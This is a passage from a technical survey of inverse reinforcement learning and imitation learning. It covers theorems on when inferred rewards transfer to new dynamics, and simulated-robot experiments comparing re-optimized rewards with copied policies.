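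*Principal angles* extend the angle between two planes to sheets with more dimensions. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both sheets contain the same line. The second, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size determines the guarantee. Suppose that each demonstrator comes within $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible score under the inferred reward. A policy re-optimized for that reward then loses at most

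$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

under *any* dynamics with the same states and actions. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the environments, the range of possible rewards and how random the demonstrator is. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The guarantee covers every possible change of dynamics, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, scores between −1 and 1, and the usual amount of randomness in the demonstrator's choices, just two of the factors that multiply $\hat{\varepsilon}$ come to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, but note that the bound describes the worst case and might be improved.

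Their simulation suggests that the angle is useful even though the bound is not. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The learner used the inferred reward in a south wind and in a grid with rearranged controls. With stronger winds, the two training environments differed more, and the inferred reward was closer to the true one and transferred better. The practical advice for collecting demonstrations is to vary the environment enough to change what the demonstrator does.

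### When the dynamics change only slightly

Often there is only one environment to learn from, and the new one is nearly the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a single demonstrator, the loss in the new environment stays small if the inferred reward fits her behavior closely and the *largest* principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small.

Skalse and Abate prove a seemingly opposite result. If the new environment's dynamics differ at all, even in one state, two rewards can both fit the demonstrations and still be as far apart there as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. This holds whatever the demonstrator did and for all the standard models of how rewards produce behavior.

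They illustrate it with a slippery grid, where choosing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions slip in the same way. Consider two rewards:

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

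On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns one point on average under either reward, choosing "left" loses one, and choosing "up" or "down" earns nothing, so even unlimited observations of the agent there can't distinguish the two rewards. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

The same trick works for a much smaller change than drying the floor completely, if the rewards are large enough. Suppose the probability of moving straight right rises from one third to 34%, leaving 33% for each diagonal. A reward of −199 for moving straight right and +101 for each diagonal averages +1 on the old floor and −1 on the new one.

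This example also explains how both theorems can be true. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound grows with the square of the largest distance between two candidate rewards, so it becomes useless if the candidates include scores in the hundreds. They also assume that rewards depend only on the state and action, which rules out the reward in this example, and Skalse and Abate agree that their own theorem no longer applies under that restriction. A small change in dynamics is therefore safe only if there is good reason to rule out both extreme rewards and rewards that differ greatly between outcomes of the same action.

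Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, even for shaping that uses the actual next state. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or make a detour. Add 900 points for entering the detour and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel. At 0.89, the detour gains 10 points, which could outweigh everything the demonstrator cared about. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model of the demonstrator can guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, except where actions have no effect on what happens next.

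These results rule out a guarantee for *every* reward a demonstrator might have, but they leave open whether typical rewards transfer. Skalse and Abate suggest that transfer could work better if true rewards are usually simple and the learner prefers simple ones, since few people would attach −199 points to one direction and +101 to its neighbor. But they leave the details to future work, and preferring simple rewards is risky when the demonstrator's biases are also unknown, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem showed.

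### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A learner that can't get more demonstrations still has to do something. Most IRL algorithms take whichever fitting reward they happen to find and plan as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose worst loss, over all the rewards that fit, is as small as possible:

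$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{R \,\in\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{fit}}} \left[ V^{*}_{\text{new}}(R) - V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}(R) \right]$$

$V^{*}_{\text{new}}(R)$ is the highest value any policy could achieve in the new environment if $R$ were the true reward, and $V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}(R)$ is the value the chosen policy $\pi$ would achieve there.

Suppose that "one point per move" and the toll are the only candidate rewards in the slick maze. The short corridor scores two points less than the long one under the first reward and two points more under the second. A learner that picks a reward arbitrarily therefore risks losing two points. If it instead takes each corridor half the time, it loses one point on average whichever reward is true, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The frozen clone, which takes the short corridor in 88% of runs, loses an average of 1.76 points under the first reward and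 0.24 under the second. In this case, copying is safer than choosing a reward arbitrarily, but splitting runs evenly between the corridors is safer than both.

Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here one point, the *uninformativeness* of the demonstrations for the task. This may be the most useful part of their proposal, because a learner can calculate it before acting. If it is too high, the learner needs more information rather than a better algorithm. The same demonstrations can be informative for one new environment and nearly useless for another.

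Planning for the worst case can be too cautious and is often computationally hard. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore minimizes the average loss over the rewards that fit. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the scores in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. The learner only has to find the average, or *centroid*, of the rewards that fit and plan for that.

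The result depends on how much weight each reward gets. In the slick maze, equal weights leave the two corridors tied. If the learner considers "one point per move" three times as likely as the toll, it always takes the long corridor. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards with scores between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They construct weights without this bias and derive a formula for the centroid. Using the centroid is a reasonable way to decide without knowing the true reward, but it adds no information about what the demonstrator wanted, and the policy may still be badly wrong for her.

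### One known target

If the learner knows where it will act, it can use that knowledge while inferring the reward. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study transfer from one environment with demonstrations to one given target. They remove the ambiguity in the reward by assuming that the learner is told, for every state, the average reward of one reference action or mix of actions. In a medical setting, this could mean assigning a known reward to giving no treatment. Shaping leaves one free number per state and the assumption supplies one equation per state, so the reward becomes unique. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the inferred reward is wrong too. The paper states that it only studies what happens after someone has fixed the ambiguity.

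The obvious method first estimates the reward and then plans with it in the target environment, so any errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. Near the correct solution, this removes the direct effect of the error left when the learner hasn't fully solved the first environment's equations, but errors in estimating the dynamics remain.

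They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations, the joint method cut the squared error of the action values by about 40%, from 5.41 to 3.17. But the loss of the final policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so better estimates barely changed the treatment decisions.

Their bound on the policy's loss also shrinks slowly, falling with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as many observations in both environments. The learner needs data from the target environment too. The sepsis experiment used 25,000 episodes from it, ten times the number of demonstration episodes. The target episodes don't have to come from an expert, but somebody has to act in that environment before the learner can.

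### What more demonstrations cannot fix

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment in which the demonstrator acts. A laboratory can often change the friction of an object or the layout of a track easily, while an expert's time is expensive. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then keeps requesting demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

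Their main result for a new environment splits the loss into two parts. After $N$ demonstrations in total, it is at most about

$$\underbrace{C\,\frac{d_{\star}\, d_U}{N}}_{\text{shrinks with data}} \;+\; \underbrace{C'\, g_{\perp}\, B^2}_{\text{does not}}$$

where $C$ and $C'$ stand for constants and slowly growing logarithms. The number $d_U$ counts the independent aspects of the reward that at least one of the available environments can reveal. A related number, $d_{\star}$, also accounts for noise in the demonstrations, and $B$ limits the size of the reward's weights. The important quantity is $g_{\perp}$, which measures how strongly good behavior in the new environment depends on aspects of the reward that *none* of the available environments reveal.

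The first part falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the number of available environments affects only the length of the initial cycle. The second part is a fixed bias. A million more runs in the original building would not show whether the demonstrator wanted to reach the goal or just liked going left, but one run after the building was rebuilt might. The bias is zero for environments that were already available for demonstrations.

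More precisely, an inferred reward transfers to environments where success depends on preferences that the demonstrator had a chance to show. Inferring it only requires demonstrations that reveal those preferences, while a policy with more inputs needs demonstrations that vary whatever is going to change.

### Small worlds and slightly random experts

These proofs assume that the demonstrator and the learner share a finite set of states and actions. The theorem of Villin and colleagues also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. A robot with a camera starts with neither a short list of states nor the right features. Villin and colleagues suggest taking features from the last layer of a neural network, but their guarantees do not yet cover errors in those features. None of the theorems covers a new body with different actions, unless someone first describes both bodies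 in the same terms.

The demonstrators are also assumed to be close to ideal: they pursue one fixed reward, know the dynamics, and choose better actions more often in exactly the way the model specifies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and Villin and colleagues extend their results to demonstrators who fall somewhat short of this, with an extra loss that grows with the shortfall. These extensions cover occasional slips but give little protection if the demonstrator procrastinates or has a false belief about the floor.

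A perfect demonstrator would be worse for these theorems than a slightly random one. In the maze, the learner could tell how strongly the demonstrator preferred the short corridor because she took the long one in 12 runs. If she had always taken the short corridor, the learner would have known that she preferred it but not by how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee weakens as the demonstrator becomes less random, and they expect similar results to be hard to obtain for a demonstrator who never errs, unless the learner can assume more about the reward.

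## Simulation experiments that compare rewards with copied policies

The transfer theorems cover small worlds where a learner can compute everything exactly. Simulated robots are a harder test, because the policy and the reward are usually neural networks that the learner has to train by trial and error.

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Researchers write a reward, train a policy on it and use that policy as the demonstrator. The learners see the demonstrations but not the reward. The researchers then change the environment. An IRL method trains a new policy there on its inferred reward, while the copied policy runs unchanged. The researchers score both policies with the true reward. They often also score a policy trained directly on the true reward, as a rough estimate of the best possible score.

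### How AIRL learns a reward

Many of these experiments use adversarial IRL (AIRL), the algorithm from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a baseline. Like GAIL, AIRL trains a classifier, or *discriminator*, to tell the demonstrator's moves from the learner's. GAIL's classifier can take any form, but AIRL builds its classifier from a learned score $f$ and the learner's current policy $\pi$:

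$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts with its current policy and records its moves.
2. It adjusts $f$ so that $D$ is higher for the demonstrator's moves and lower for its own.
3. It gives each of its own moves the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
4. It improves its policy on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

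The term $-\log \pi$ gives a higher reward to moves that the learner makes too rarely. Suppose $f$ already equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities at the fork in the dry maze, −0.13 for the short corridor and −2.12 for the long one. A learner that picks each corridor half the time gets a reward of 0.57 for the short one and −1.43 for the long one, so it shifts toward the short one. Once it takes the short corridor 88% of the time, as the demonstrator does, both rewards are zero and it stops shifting.

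At that point $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. In AIRL, this means $e^{f} = \pi$, so $f$ still contains the demonstrator's preferences.

But $f$ is then $\log \pi$, and using this as the reward reproduces the old policy under any dynamics. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into the state-only reward $g$ and the shaping term $h$ of the transfer theorems, and keeps only $g$ after training. The guarantee for $g$ assumes deterministic dynamics and perfect training, so experiments are needed to test whether the split works for a simulated robot.

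### The moved wall and the disabled legs

The 2017 experiments began with random environments of 16 states and four actions. When the dynamics changed, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward was optimal. A version of AIRL whose reward could also depend on actions learned the advantage instead, and its policy was only slightly better than random.

In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, passing a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. No method except state-only AIRL produced policies that consistently reached the goal. The policy copied by GAIL followed its old route, which was now blocked, and scored −29.9. Re-optimizing a reward from GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that scores whole paths at once, did worse, at about −41. A copied policy can therefore score higher than one optimized for a badly inferred reward, even when the copied route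 is blocked.

The best-known test used a simulated four-legged body called the ant. The demonstrator ran forward on four legs, and the researchers then shrank and disabled the front two.

| What carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| State-only AIRL reward, re-optimized | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 |
| True reward, optimized directly | 315.5 |

The GAIL policy was nearly optimal on the intact ant but failed to move the disabled one forward. When trained with AIRL's reward, the disabled ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in no demonstration. This is good evidence that an inferred reward can produce new behavior suited to a new body. But the ant scored only about two-fifths as high as it did when trained with the true reward.

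The state-only restriction also lowered scores when the environment did not change. On a running task called half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. The drops on three other tasks were much smaller.

### When an inferred reward is no better than a copy

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reused the disabled ant to compare rewards inferred from a single demonstration. Its method, ML-IRL, alternates small improvements to the policy with small changes to the reward that make the demonstration more likely. ML-IRL's state-only reward scored 187.69 on the disabled ant, compared with 320.15 for the true reward and 156.45 for a competing method, f-IRL. The paper's table lists AIRL at 130.3, identical to the 2017 result, so the AIRL figure is probably not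 an independent replication.

The reward from a fourth method, IQ-Learn, scored −1.04. IQ-Learn estimates $Q$, the value of an action and everything that follows it, and derives the reward from that estimate. Since $Q$ depends on what the four-legged ant's actions lead to, errors in the estimate can make the reward depend on the original body's dynamics. IQ-Learn imitates well on that body, so good imitation does not reliably predict whether a method's reward will transfer.

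A reward can also fail because, by the end of adversarial training, the classifier only has to separate excellent behavior from slightly better behavior, and it loses the ability to judge clumsy behavior. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, found that GAIL's final classifiers gave poor half-cheetah runs higher rewards than good ones. This is a serious problem when the reward is used to train a new policy, because the new policy starts out clumsy.

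The DARL method saves a copy of the classifier every five rounds and averages the scores from all the copies. It also gives the classifier compressed descriptions of states and actions that contain as little information as possible about the next state. This is meant to keep the dynamics out of the reward while still allowing the reward to depend on actions.

Luo and colleagues tested four simulated bodies under gravity ranging from about half to almost twice the normal strength. They checked how often the inferred reward gave the same result as the true reward on whether a training step had improved the policy. DARL's reward matched the true one in 91 to 94% of steps, compared with 29 to 61% for state-only AIRL. Policies trained on DARL's reward performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward and no worse than a frozen GAIL policy. The other adversarial rewards, including AIRL's,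 failed to train a policy. For those methods, keeping the copied policy would probably have been better.

A learned reward can identify the goal correctly but give an agent little guidance for reaching it. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested several IRL methods on four demonstrations of a point moving to the center of a plane, with paths that together formed an X. The maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, learned rewards that were high along the X and low everywhere else, so an agent starting between the arms had almost no indication of which way to go.

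BC-IRL improves a policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and changes the reward to narrow that gap. Because the policy explores during training, the reward also has to be useful away from the demonstrations. On the 2D plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose steadily toward the center from every side.

Policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal when they started from new points, compared with 0.53 for policies trained on AIRL's reward. With three times as much training, the policy using AIRL's reward reached 0.08, so AIRL's apparent failure to transfer was largely due to too little training.

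Szot and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with copied policies directly, on a simulated robot arm. The demonstrations covered goals in a cube with 20-centimeter sides, and the tests used larger cubes, up to about 20 times the volume. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal.

| Side of test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Cloned policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
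| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

In the middle row, re-optimizing either reward worked far better than copying. In the last row, AIRL's reward no longer had any advantage. The arm and its dynamics stayed the same, so these results cover new goals but not changes in physics.

Running forward and reaching for a point are also very simple goals. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses eight richer tasks in a two-dimensional world of colored blocks, such as arranging the blocks in a line or sorting them by shape. For each task, people gave all the demonstrations from one fixed arrangement. The tests varied positions, colors, shapes, the number of blocks, or friction and motor strength, sometimes all together. Toyer and colleagues chose arrangements from which a human observer could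 work out the goal after a few demonstrations.

Cloning and GAIL both overfit heavily to the demonstrated arrangement. Shifting, rotating and recoloring the training images made the learners ignore small changes, but this was not enough when a new arrangement required substantially different behavior. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, an IRL approach, but could not get it to perform well on most of the tasks, so the benchmark doesn't show that inferring a reward would have solved the problem.

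### One training environment or ten

All of these learners saw demonstrations in a single environment or arrangement, which makes a reward harder to identify. The most informative comparison so far comes from Villin and colleagues, who varied both the method and the number of training environments. They tested IRL and cloning from one environment, a robust imitation method called RIME that trains a single policy on demonstrations from several environments, and their own method, in which the learner chooses where the demonstrator acts.

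Each environment had 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues drew a random reward for every combination of state and action, and the demonstrator followed the action-by-action model exactly. Each method received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. The test used 1,000 new environments, where actions had random outcomes instead of the deterministic ones in training.

They built the sets of ten training environments in several ways. In a *uniformly diverse* set, rewards transfer about equally poorly between any two environments. In an *arbitrarily diverse* set, some environments resemble the others while a few are very unusual. The table gives the loss (lower is better) in the worst of the 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

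| Method | Training environments | In each new environment | Loss, uniformly diverse | Loss, arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses | Ten available | Re-optimizes | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, environments in rotation | Ten | Re-optimizes | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | Several | Same policy everywhere | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioral cloning | One | Same policy everywhere | 15.05 | 20.01 |
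| IRL | One | Re-optimizes | 18.18 | 24.36 |

With one training environment, cloning beat IRL in both columns, even though IRL re-optimized for every test and the clone did not. The theory of shaping predicts this result because the inferred reward contained parts of the old dynamics, and those errors hurt performance when IRL optimized the reward in a new environment.

In the uniformly diverse sets, variety mattered much more than the choice of method. Moving from one environment to ten in rotation cut IRL's loss by about 15 points, while the gap between IRL in rotation and RIME with varied demonstrations was less than two points. These results suggest that adding a second kind of training environment would usually help more than switching to a better algorithm.

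The results on the arbitrarily diverse sets complicate this advice. IRL in rotation did only slightly better than a policy cloned from one environment, and RIME did worse than the clone. IRL did clearly better only when the learner chose its environments, which cut the loss to about half of RIME's. The learner concentrated on the most isolated environment and a few that transferred well to the others, whereas rotation used many demonstrations from environments that added little new information.

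Variety is also hard to measure. The transfer theorems use the second principal angle, which averaged about 33 degrees between environments in the arbitrarily diverse sets and 2 degrees in the uniformly diverse sets. A larger angle should help transfer according to the theorems, but every method did worse after training on the arbitrarily diverse sets. One possible reason is that the search used to generate them often rerouted actions to the starting state, which may have kept the demonstrator from reaching some states.

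In a second experiment, which used sets of 100 small mazes, the learner often made a seemingly strange choice: it asked for demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that she had no preference among the other cells. A clone trained on the same demonstrations would have learned to wander. By choosing its mazes, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100.

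The comparison omits two important baselines: a clone trained on pooled demonstrations from all ten environments, and a policy that receives a description of its environment. RIME is therefore the only example of copying from varied data. Villin and colleagues did include GAIL, with results of 26.62 and 96.06, but they re-optimized its learned score for each new environment. GAIL's learned score is not meant for that use, so these results are weak evidence of how its copied policy would have performed.

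### Practice for only one side

In most of these experiments, the reward learner trains again after the change and the copied policy does not. In the main BC-IRL comparison on the plane, for example, each new policy trained for five million steps, as many as it took to learn the reward. In Villin and colleagues' tests, the reward learner plans with an exact model of each new environment, while the copied policy has no information about which environment it is in. No single policy is likely to be best in all 1,000 environments, so a fixed policy would lose some reward even if it copied the demonstrator perfectly.

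Fresh training alone cannot explain the successes, because GAN-GCL, IQ-Learn and the version of AIRL that could reward actions also had it, and their rewards still failed. Further training can even make a policy worse. On one set of new goals for the robot arm, AIRL's policy succeeded in 74% of attempts without further training, but in only 5% after Szot and colleagues continued to train it on AIRL's reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the same reward succeeded almost every time, so the problem seems to lie in how the old policy and the reward interacted.

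Supporters of IRL can reply that the purpose of a reward is to make use of practice, since without a score there is no way to tell whether practice is improving a policy. That defense is fair when practice is quick and safe, as it is for a simulated ant. In that case, the frozen comparison shows whether a reward is worth keeping for later use. It does not settle which method to choose when practice is slow or dangerous, or whether the reward contains more transferable information than the policy.

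Zeng and colleagues also tested another alternative to transferring a reward, in which they kept the demonstration from the four-legged ant but ran all of the learning on the disabled one. ML-IRL scored 221.51 this way, compared with 187.69 when it transferred a finished reward. AIRL did worse, scoring −5.39 compared with 130.3. If the demonstrations are still available, inferring the reward again in the new environment can therefore work better than transferring it, but this depends on the method.

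An imitator could also learn when not to act. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a copying method that receives demonstrations from the old environment and recordings from the new one without labels for the right actions. The method can abstain where the old demonstrations are a poor guide, and its guarantees hold however the dynamics change. In the maze with the new wall, a robot using this method might stop and ask for help instead of pushing against the wall forever. It wouldn't reach the goal, but in a hospital or on a road, stopping could matter more than a higher average score.

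New rules are harder for a copied policy to handle. If a corridor becomes off-limits, a planner can search for the best route that avoids it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a copied policy may violate such a constraint when transferred, so it isn't always a usable baseline.

The choice of demonstrators may also favor rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares IRL and cloning within one environment. When each method's assumptions hold and the outcome of every move is certain, both improve at the same rate with more data. IRL is preferable if a simple reward explains the demonstrator's behavior but her policy is hard to write down, while cloning is preferable if a simple policy fits her behavior and none of the candidate rewards does. A program trained to maximize a "run forward" reward is therefore the ideal demonstrator for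 IRL. Villin and colleagues' demonstrator is even more convenient, since the learner knows exactly how random her choices are. If the demonstrators were people with habits and false beliefs, cloning could easily outperform IRL.

Some newer studies don compare inferred rewards with copied policies. *ConTraIRL* (2026) tests whether rewards transfer to new combinations of dynamics and goals, and gives the learner a few of the demonstrator's states from each target setting. Its three baselines are another transferable reward, a method that matches the demonstrator's states directly, and a different contrastive method for learning rewards, so none is a frozen copied policy. Such a test can show which reward transfers best, but not whether to infer a reward at all. An experiment to decide that would give both methods the same varied human demonstrations, indicate to the copied policy which environment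 it was in, and count the reward learner's practice as a disadvantage.

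## Imitation when the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's

An imitator in a new environment can run its copied policy unchanged, or it can keep learning there, using the old demonstrations as a guide.

Copying actions fails when the same action has a different effect. Suppose a 10-kilogram cart rolls toward a wall at 4 meters per second, and the demonstrator starts braking 4 meters away with a force of 20 newtons. The cart slows by 2 meters per second every second and stops just as it reaches the wall. The learner's cart weighs 20 kilograms, so the same force slows it half as quickly and it hits the wall at 2.8 meters per second. The learner needed to brake with 40 newtons. More demonstrations with the lighter cart would not help, because they all show the wrong force for the heavier one.

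### Matching states instead of actions

The demonstrated positions and speeds are still a good guide for the heavy cart, even though the forces are not. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) therefore keeps the sequence of states and lets the learner find its own actions. Its method, SAIL, predicts the state the demonstrator would reach next, and an *inverse dynamics model* gives the action that would take the learner there. The learner first fits this model to its own random movements, so the model should give 40 newtons for the heavy cart.

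SAIL also trains a function $\phi$ that is high for states common in the demonstrations and low for states common in the learner's own runs. In a run of $T$ steps, each step earns

$$r(s,s') = \frac{1}{T}\left[\phi(s') - \text{average of } \phi \text{ over the demonstrations}\right]$$

The total score is minus the *Wasserstein distance* between the two collections of states, which measures how far one collection would have to move to become the other. Reinforcement learning maximizes this score, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the actions from the inverse model. The score alone is not enough because it ignores the order of states. Liu and colleagues point out that ten slow laps and a hundred fast ones pass through roughly the same states.

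On a simulated ant with its front legs shortened by a quarter, SAIL scored 3,306 and a cloned policy scored 1,042. On an ant with a tenth of the normal density, the cloned policy did better, scoring 4,937 to SAIL's 4,335, so some changes in dynamics do little harm to a copied policy. GAIL and AIRL scored below zero on both modified ants, but neither got above about 340 on the normal ant, so their failures are weak evidence about the effect of changing the body.

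An accurate inverse model can be hard to learn (*Learning from Observation*, 2025). I2L, the method in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020), does not need one. It keeps the five learner runs whose states look most like the demonstrator's and runs AIRL with them as the demonstrations, so the learner has already performed every action it imitates. As the learner improves, better runs replace the worst of the five. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) instead uses a separate policy, trained in the learner's environment, as the demonstrator.

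I2L received a single demonstration of 1,000 states without actions. On a half-cheetah with twice the normal density, it scored 3,975, compared with 923 for a version of GAIL that also matched only states. With no change in density, GAIL scored higher, with 5,974 to I2L's 5,240.

State matching fails if the learner can't follow the demonstrated path. Suppose the heavy cart's brakes provide at most 30 newtons. A learner that tracks the demonstration step by step keeps rolling at full speed until it is 4 meters from the wall, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the wall at 2 meters per second. A learner with a reward for stopping before the wall would start braking at least 5.3 meters away.

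One fix that *Learning from Observation* describes is to estimate how feasible each demonstration is for the learner. The learner could then favor a demonstration with earlier braking, if there is one. If every demonstrator braked late, the learner needs to know what the braking was for.

### Correcting for the gap in dynamics

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, keep AIRL's comparison of states and actions but add a correction for the change in dynamics. Their method is called DYNAIL. Write $T_D$ for the demonstrator's dynamics and $T_L$ for the learner's. Leaving out the starting state, the path version of the maximum-entropy model gives a path $\tau$ this probability in the demonstrator's environment:

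$$p_D(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_t T_D(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\, e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

The learner's policy produces the same path in its own environment with probability

$$p_L(\tau) = \prod_t T_L(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The learner should prefer paths that would have been likely for the demonstrator, so it maximizes the average of $\log p_D - \log p_L$ over its own paths. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

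$$\sum_t \Big[\, r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \underbrace{\log T_D(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t) - \log T_L(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}_{\Phi} \,\Big] - \log Z$$

The first two terms are AIRL's usual reward, and $\Phi$ is the correction. It is zero if the dynamics are the same.

Suppose moves in the maze's short corridor failed 1% of the time for the demonstrator and fail 50% of the time for the learner. A successful move has a correction of $\log(0.99/0.5)$, or 0.68, and a failed one has a correction of $\log(0.01/0.5)$, or −3.91. The learner's average correction is −1.61 per attempt. Moves in the long corridor fail equally often for both, so the correction there is zero, which gives the learner a reason to switch to that corridor.

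DYNAIL estimates $\Phi$ without modeling either environment. One classifier sees a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the probability $q_{sas}$ that the move came from the demonstrator. A second sees only the state and action, and gives $q_{sa}$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Phi = \log\frac{q_{sas}}{1-q_{sas}} - \log\frac{q_{sa}}{1-q_{sa}}$$

The second term removes the effect of any difference in how often the demonstrator and the learner choose the action. If they choose it equally often, the odds that a failed move is the demonstrator's are 1 to 50, and $\log(1/50)$ is again −3.91.

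Liu and colleagues trained DYNAIL with 40 demonstrations from an intact ant and tested it on ants with one or two crippled legs. Over 20 trials, its learning curves were higher than those of cloning, AIRL and four other methods, and its lead was larger with two crippled legs. In another test, a half-cheetah could earn reward by running in either direction, but an obstacle stood behind it. DYNAIL, which learned to run forward from the demonstrations, beat a policy trained on the true reward. That policy had learned to run backward, which is easier, and hit the obstacle.

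On average, $\Phi$ is never positive, so it penalizes helpful changes as well as harmful ones. If somebody installed a moving walkway in the short corridor, the correction would steer the learner away from it. The derivation also assumes that anything that can happen to the learner could have happened to the demonstrator. The carts violate this assumption because no braking force has the same effect on both, so $\Phi$ is minus infinity for everything except rolling on without braking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulators without randomness can break the assumption, and they limit the size of the correction in practice. Their theoretical guarantee covers only how the learned policy would behave back in the *demonstrator's* environment.

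### One policy for many dynamics

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes RIME, the single-policy method that did worse than IRL with well-chosen environments in the tests by Villin and colleagues. RIME trains the policy for changes in dynamics in advance instead of adapting it afterward. Chae, Han and colleagues sample a few versions of the dynamics, such as half and one and a half times normal gravity, collect demonstrations from a separate expert in each, and train one policy in all of them.

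With two environments and two experts, there are four classifiers, one for each combination of expert and environment in which the policy acts. In every state, the policy's score comes from the expert it resembles least, so it can't do well by imitating one expert and ignoring the other.

Chae and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper at those two gravity settings and tested it at 21 settings from 50% to 150%.

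| Method | Average score | Score at the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 | 2,332 |
| Worst expert chosen over whole runs, not in each state | 2,020 | 1,354 |
| GAIL on pooled demonstrations | 1,798 | 959 |
| Cloning on pooled demonstrations | 1,130 | 649 |

This is good evidence that one policy can work under dynamics between those it was trained on. It also partly answers the complaint that experiments test copying with too little variety in the demonstrations, since the cloned policy had demonstrations from both settings and still performed badly.

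A single policy can't always match every expert. At the same position and speed, one expert brakes a light cart with 20 newtons and another brakes a heavy cart with 40. If the policy averages the two and brakes with 30, the heavy cart hits the wall. The policy needs either a rule that works for both carts, such as braking harder whenever the cart is moving too fast for the distance left, or the cart's weight as an input.

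### Inverse reinforcement learning with an opponent

IRL has its own version of the problem when the learner has to infer the reward in an environment unlike the demonstrator's. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a maximum-entropy learner that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state. They compare the policy it learns from her demonstrations, $\pi_2$, with the policy $\pi_1$ it would have learned from an expert in its own environment. Measured by the true reward,

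$$\left|V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left|T_L(s' \mid s,a) - T_D(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in any state. The possible loss grows in proportion to the distance between the two dynamics.

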